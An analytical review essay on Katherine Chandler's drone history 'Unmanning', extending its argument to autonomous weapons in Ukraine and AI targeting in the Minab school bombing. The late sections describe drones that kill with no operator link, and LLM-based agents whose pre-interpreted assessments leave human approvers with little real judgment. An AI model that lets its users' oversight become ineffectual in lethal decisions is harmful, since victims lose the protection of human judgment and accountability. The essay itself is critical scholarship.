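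On 9 June 1982, Israeli drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley sent live video to commanders while others acted as decoys. Syrian crews fired most of their missiles at the decoys, and Israeli fighters attacked while the crews were reloading. Within two hours, Israel had destroyed most of the missile batteries and about 22 aircraft, with very few losses. The US Navy then acquired an Israeli design, the Pioneer, which it tested in 1985 and used in the 1991 war against Iraq. Pong reports that the Israeli drones also led to a prototype of the Predator. Chandler argues that the American military also adopted tactics described in a 1986 CIA report on the Lebanon war, and later presented them as legitimate targeted killing rather than terrorism.

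The Israeli drones had done what their users wanted, so Chandler looks for failure in how the United States acquired them. She recovers a largely forgotten case involving bribes and preferential contracts, which Pong calls the largest military corruption case the FBI has prosecuted. Pong dates the acquisition to 1991, although the Navy had been testing the Pioneer since 1985. Chandler draws on the anthropologist Akhil Gupta, who studied how people in India talk about corruption, to challenge the habit of treating corruption as a problem of poorer countries.

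She then uses the word in its computing sense, as in a corrupted file, and compares the history of drones to "a faulty data file" in which a story of technical advance has overwritten the politics. She likewise treats glitches in drone video as signs of failures in the system behind it.

The bribery case is good evidence because it shows the part officials and contractors played in what would otherwise look like a sensible purchase after a battlefield success. The comparison with faulty data is much weaker. A dropped signal, unlike a bribe, is usually an accident. A corrupt contract is also not evidence about whether the pictures are reliable, and in the Bekaa Valley they were good enough to find the missile batteries.

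### "Nobody's Perfect"

Ryan's fifteen-minute comedy, which gives the book's conclusion its title, opens with eccentric early flying machines and an exploding Firebee. Men in black inspect a wreck while the narrator explains that the company keeps "undertakers, mourners and rock kickers" on the payroll. At the end he says the engineers have learned very well "how to bury their mistakes". Chandler reads the title as a pun. "Nobody" is the pilot, whose absence was supposed to make the aircraft politically safe, but the film shows how many bodies the work involved.

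One scene fits her argument less well. Two people's hands fight over a control panel as they argue about whether the drone should go up or down, and the drone then flies into the plane that launched it. The collision footage comes from a real accident on 3 January 1966, which nearly killed the launch plane's crew. One of the engineers on board blamed a circuit failure. The film's makers invented a human error to explain a technical one, which is the reverse of unmanning. Chandler notices the switch and takes it as further evidence that human and mechanical failure are entangled.

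The film also shows that admitting failure need not be embarrassing. Schwanhausser screened it for an Israeli delegation in 1970 (the dissertation dates the film to 1972, so one date must be wrong, unless there was an earlier cut). The visitors reportedly said it had sold them on the drones, because a company that could laugh at its mistakes had obviously fixed them.

### Failure or progress

Chandler writes that Thomas Ehrhard and other historians, like Newcome, arrange drones as a family tree, though they admit that the record is patchy. Her best evidence against such trees is that a drone's place in them can change. In the early 1980s Fahrney was trying to persuade editors that his television drone was the ancestor of the cruise missile, but the Navy now calls the drone the first unmanned combat aircraft. Later weapons had given people a reason to reclassify the same machine.

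However, a branching history can include dead ends, and Chandler's own research shows that some programmes did grow out of earlier ones. Fahrney's team turned a plane used to control target drones into their first assault drone, and Ryan's engineers turned a target into a spy plane. The Air Force paid for that conversion through Big Safari, a fast-track office that also handled arming the Predator almost forty years later. These links are more than patterns noticed in hindsight, though they don't make the Predator inevitable.

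Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald offer a third kind of explanation in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025). They ask why the United States built the drones it did, and why they suit a war like Ukraine's so badly. According to Robert Coventry's summary in *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), they point to the beliefs that technology advances in sudden leaps that reward whoever moves first, and that the American public won't tolerate casualties. The traditions of each armed service then determine which ideas get funding and which aircraft enter use.

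Much of Chandler's material fits this account. The 1961 position paper shows officials worrying about a captured pilot. Fahrney blamed the end of the assault drone partly on Admiral John Towers, one of the Navy's first aviators, who was reluctant to see a pilot "displaced by a robot". Schneider and Macdonald can better explain why one project got money and another didn't, because they compare decisions across the services. But Coventry complains that they almost ignore the CIA, which pioneered the Predator. Chandler starts with a CIA strike and asks who gets left out of the story once the aircraft is flying, a question Schneider and Macdonald largely leave aside.

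Chandler's choice of cases limits what her method can prove. UBC Press' *Katherine Chandler*, a distributor's page for the book, describes them as "a series of failed experiments". A handful of cancelled or crash-prone projects is enough to refute the idea that drones advanced steadily because the technology was bound to succeed. Krupar, in Antipode, credits the book with shattering that assumption. But these cases can't show how often drone programmes failed, or whether they failed more often than other aircraft programmes. To find out, a historian might start with a 1988 government list that Chandler mentions, which covers more than a hundred models built since 1917. They could count how many entered service and compare them with piloted aircraft of the same years, many of which also crashed or were cancelled.

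"Failure" also means different things in different chapters: gunners who missed, a weapon cancelled before it was used, photographs that weren't taken, and a bribe paid for an aircraft that worked. Chandler can fairly reply that she is looking for the people in the system, not estimating a failure rate, and that accidents are a sensible place to find them. If those people also disappear from accounts of drones that worked, disavowal doesn't depend on failure. Of her cases, only the Bekaa Valley comes close to testing this.

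## How reviewers received the book, and whether it holds for autonomous weapons

Reviewers liked *Unmanning*, and those who challenged Chandler mostly wanted her to extend the argument. Beryl Pong's review in Society and Space comes closest to criticism. She compares the book with two broader histories of violence from the air, Antoine Bousquet's *The Eye of War* and Caren Kaplan's *Aerial Aftermaths* (both 2018). She writes that Chandler's tighter focus "may at times make for a more constricted view of drone history", but thinks the depth of the archival work makes up for it.

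Chandler's detailed research uncovered the crossed wires and the Ryan employee who went on almost every mission over Vietnam. Showing whether unmanning is an American habit or happens in any state with drones would require studying more countries. The review in *Law, Culture and the Humanities* suggests something similar, at least in the line that UBC Press reprints on its page for the book, which praises Chandler for inviting "the wider geographical deployment of this approach". Such extracts are a poor guide to what reviewers disliked, because publishers choose them to sell books.

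Katharine Hall asks whether unmanning also occurs outside war, in policing and especially in the use of body cameras. She cites scholars who think video, first seen as a way for the public to watch the police, has become one of the ways police violence is sustained. Her example fits disavowal better than unmanning, because the officer is visibly present and nobody can claim that a machine acted. But a police department can treat footage as if it needed no interpretation, so that the officer's choice to see someone as a threat is overlooked. Officials used the video from Zhawar Kili in much the same way.

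The Antipode symposium has an introduction by Krupar, Chandler's colleague at Georgetown, and commentaries by three scholars. Alison Williams wrote about disruption and the messy aftermaths of drone projects. Craig Jones used the ideas of corruption and secrecy to discuss failed strikes, and Geoff Boyce placed drones within American counterinsurgency and the legal arrangements that ensure impunity. Chandler replied by explaining her method and tracing the book's history from a protest in 2002 to the pandemic of 2020.

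Jones and Boyce were building on the book, but their points also strengthen the objection that ordinary secrecy explains much of what Chandler attributes to unmanning. According to another extract on the publisher's page, credited to Antipode, today's failed experiments "do not so much crash" as maim and kill. In most of Chandler's historical cases of failure, the military lost an aircraft, whereas three men died at Zhawar Kili in what the villagers said was a mistake.

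The extract from *Technology and Culture* endorses the thesis on the grounds that the word "unmanned" "disconnects machine action from political accountability". In the publisher's extract, the *Cultural Studies* review, *From the archives of drone failure*, recommends the book at a time when "more secretive, varied, and autonomous technologies" are replacing the familiar drones. The claim that most needs evidence is that hiding the operators made killing easier, and neither Pong nor Hall asks what evidence would show this.

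Anna Jackman, a geographer at the University of Reading, has since studied the people who staff drones now. Her paper *‘Manning’ the ‘unmanned’* (2023) cites Chandler for the history of American drones and as an example of archival research, but doesn't test the book's argument. Jackman did her fieldwork at two military drone conferences in London, in 2014 and 2015, and on commercial training courses. The US Air Force has repeatedly run short of drone pilots and sensor operators, and Jackman argues that their labour both makes the drone work and limits what it can do.

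Her conferences complicate Chandler's political claim. The officers and trainers there talked at length about staffing and "human factors", and objected to debates that focus on the aircraft. People in the trade discuss the human part of drones quite freely, so any disavowal must happen mainly when the military addresses outsiders. The shortage also gives an air force a practical reason to want weapons that need fewer operators.

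### Chandler on military AI

Soon after the book came out, Chandler wrote about machine learning in *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). She argues that AI "cannot be uncoupled from human actions". People choose the data, label it, and decide how accurate a system must be before anyone uses it.

Her main subject is bias. Suppose engineers trained a system to recognise combatants using records of the war in Afghanistan, where age and gender had helped determine whom soldiers treated as an acceptable target. The system would learn to classify men of military age as combatants, including civilians. A judgment that had depended on circumstances would become a fixed rule. Leaving gender out of the data might not help, because clothing or signs of a weapon can stand in for it.

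She also describes an exercise in which military cadets programmed small robotic tanks, armed with spears, to attack balloons. Red balloons stood for enemy fighters and other colours for civilians. Some cadets programmed their tanks to turn away from civilians, while others produced tanks that speared everything. Chandler takes this to show that the results of autonomous weapons "remain tied to human decisions". But she acknowledges that real combatants aren't marked by colour, and that if a model can't tell them from civilians, it would not matter that its users had chosen to protect civilians. This concedes a lot, because it means a human decision can be present in the system and still fail to control what the weapon does.

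The report's one battlefield case is from Libya. A United Nations panel wrote that on 27 March 2020 drones capable of choosing their own targets may have "hunted down" retreating fighters. The weapon, the Kargu-2, can work with or without a remote operator, and it was unclear whether one had been involved. The manufacturer's promotional video showed it exploding in front of a square target, which shows little about how it would track a person. Chandler concludes that users of such weapons "can draw on uncertainty to deflect criticism". That is close to disavowal, except that officials needn't deny human involvement if nobody can find out whether there was any.

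Chandler is now a fellow at UNIDIR, where she is expanding the 2021 report. According to UNIDIR's page about her, she also belongs to a three-year Danish-funded project on the "distributed agency" of humans and machines in military AI, led by Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark. Bode and Nadibaidze set out the idea behind the project in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. They argue that when a person decides with the help of AI, the decision combines the two and the line between them blurs. They add that anything an AI system appears to do on its own comes from earlier work by programmers, data labellers and other people, which has become "invisible" by the time someone uses the system. *Who acts?* (2026), a conference paper, similarly treats agency in military AI as something humans and AI systems form together.

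Human work can become invisible without anyone disavowing it. A data labeller, for example, may be out of sight simply because the chain of work is long. The idea of distributed agency could even help an official avoid blame, since it is hard to hold any one person responsible for an act attributed to a whole system. Chandler's term, "disavowal", keeps attention on who is denying the human role.

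### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 *New Scientist* published Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of a battlefield test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones switched to an onboard AI mode and searched for targets inside a defined area. Smith writes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that from then on the drones had no connection to anyone and sent back no video.

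The story depends on the word of Kokhanovskyy, whose business is making drones. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and probably won't. Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without a person.

Chandler finished the book and the UNIDIR report before the test took place, so neither applies her argument to it. The test is still a hard case for her argument, because the drones worked as intended and no operator was watching.

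People were still involved. Engineers built the quadcopters and gave them software that could find targets. Somebody chose the area, presumably judging that anyone there would be a Russian soldier, and somebody launched the drones knowing that they would cut their own link. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". But nobody chose the two men, and with no video, nobody at a control station could have seen whether they were wounded or trying to surrender.

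On one reading, human agency only moved earlier. Chandler's remarks on the cadets support this, as does the legal position, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes and rejects, that the people who deploy such a weapon are responsible for whatever follows. Seen this way, the test resembles shelling a field, where the gunners don't see whom they kill either. The human choice is in one respect plainer than at Zhawar Kili, because an order to destroy everything doesn't depend on anyone interpreting a gesture.

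On the other reading, the test removed a human decision. In March 2026, Smith had written about weapons that could navigate by themselves and finish an attack despite jamming, but a person still chose the target. The Bakhmut test, he writes, "appears to remove that last human step". Mako agrees, and contrasts the test with current American practice, in which AI may help find or rank targets but a person keeps the authority to attack. He adds that the laws of war require human judgment about who is a combatant, whether the harm to civilians would be disproportionate, and what precautions to take.

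Both readings accept the same events but differ over what counts as the decision to kill. Whoever chose the field also chose the timing and accepted the risk of error, and those choices did move earlier. But nobody ever judged whether a particular man had put his hands up, and nobody could have judged it at launch, because it depended on what he did afterwards. The comparison with artillery is also limited, because a shell doesn't search a field for people.

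Chandler's descriptive claim therefore holds for autonomous weapons only in a weaker form. People remain in the system, but their presence no longer implies that a person judged the target. Saying that agency has "moved" can hide the fact that a person may not have judged the target, just as saying "the machine decided" can hide the people who chose to launch a weapon they could neither watch nor recall.

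The book's argument about disavowal applies less well here, because it concerns officials who hide human involvement. In this case the drone maker advertised that nobody took part in the final decision, while the government maintains that its weapons always involve somebody. Governments under pressure over autonomous weapons have a reason to overstate the human role, and they could use the kind of secrecy that once hid a CIA crew to conceal that nobody was involved.

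### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A second case has better physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of the attack. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Ukrainian officials said its Nvidia minicomputer, which costs a few hundred dollars, was not encrypted. Experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

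These findings come from one side in the war. The *Times* reporters did see and photograph the minicomputers in two similar drones, though the wreckage of the fatal one doesn't appear in their article.

The experts believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where it picks its final target, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider, this drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching a tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

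This is true, but the drone didn't select the victims either. It was heading for a propane tank and hit something else. Humans made the choice that did most to endanger people, which was to attack a petrol station in a city. Anyone who sends explosives towards propane tanks there can expect to kill people nearby, whether a pilot or a computer steers the drone at the end. The idea that agency moved earlier fits this strike much better than it fits Bakhmut.

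Chandler's method also works well here. She expects crashes to make the people involved visible again, and the wreckage preserved traces of what people had decided before launch. Mako had warned that autonomous weapons may leave few operator logs or video recordings, which would make violations easier to deny. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia had other evidence, but only because nobody had encrypted the computer. The traces are evidence of human decisions but don't show who made them.

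Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that criminal law can reach those people. He argues that it requires intent tied to a specific attack, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while no one is watching. Zaporizhzhia is a poor example of this, because deaths at a petrol station are easy to foresee. His argument is stronger for a drone that misidentifies someone in a place its operators had good reason to think was empty of civilians. He wants a treaty that binds the states that field unpredictable weapons and makes the companies that build them liable. The week after he wrote, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

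### When a person still approves the strike

A person who approves each strike may have less control than it seems. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues this about agents built on large language models, which can break a goal into steps and use sensors and databases to carry them out. In her example, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent searches all the available data, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and names the most likely truck. In doing so, such an agent can decide which sensors to trust and when it has enough evidence.

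The commander then judges a picture that the agent has already interpreted. Davidovic concludes that human judgment becomes ineffectual in the parts of a military operation where such agents work, even with people on duty. She accepts that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using agents this way, and she rejects a ban as unrealistic.

In the 2010 Uruzgan strike, an analyst reported a child, the Predator's pilot resisted, and a transcript preserved the exchange. An agent combining the same information might have passed on a single assessment. That assessment could have been more accurate than the pilot's, but there might have been no record of the disagreement that later let people work out who had misread the video. This comes closer to unmanning, in Chandler's sense, than the Bakhmut test does. People would still build the agent and approve the strike, but the assessment on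 the screen would look like a plain reading of the data.

The 2026 bombing of a school in Minab, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, shows how blame can circulate when people, data and software all have a part. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) relays reports citing American officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the company Palantir, which says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude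 was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

Amodei answered a question about software by pointing to a person, whereas the headline writer in Chandler's earlier example described a killing and left the people out. Blaming old intelligence also leads back to people, because somebody was responsible for keeping it current and somebody disregarded the warnings. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.
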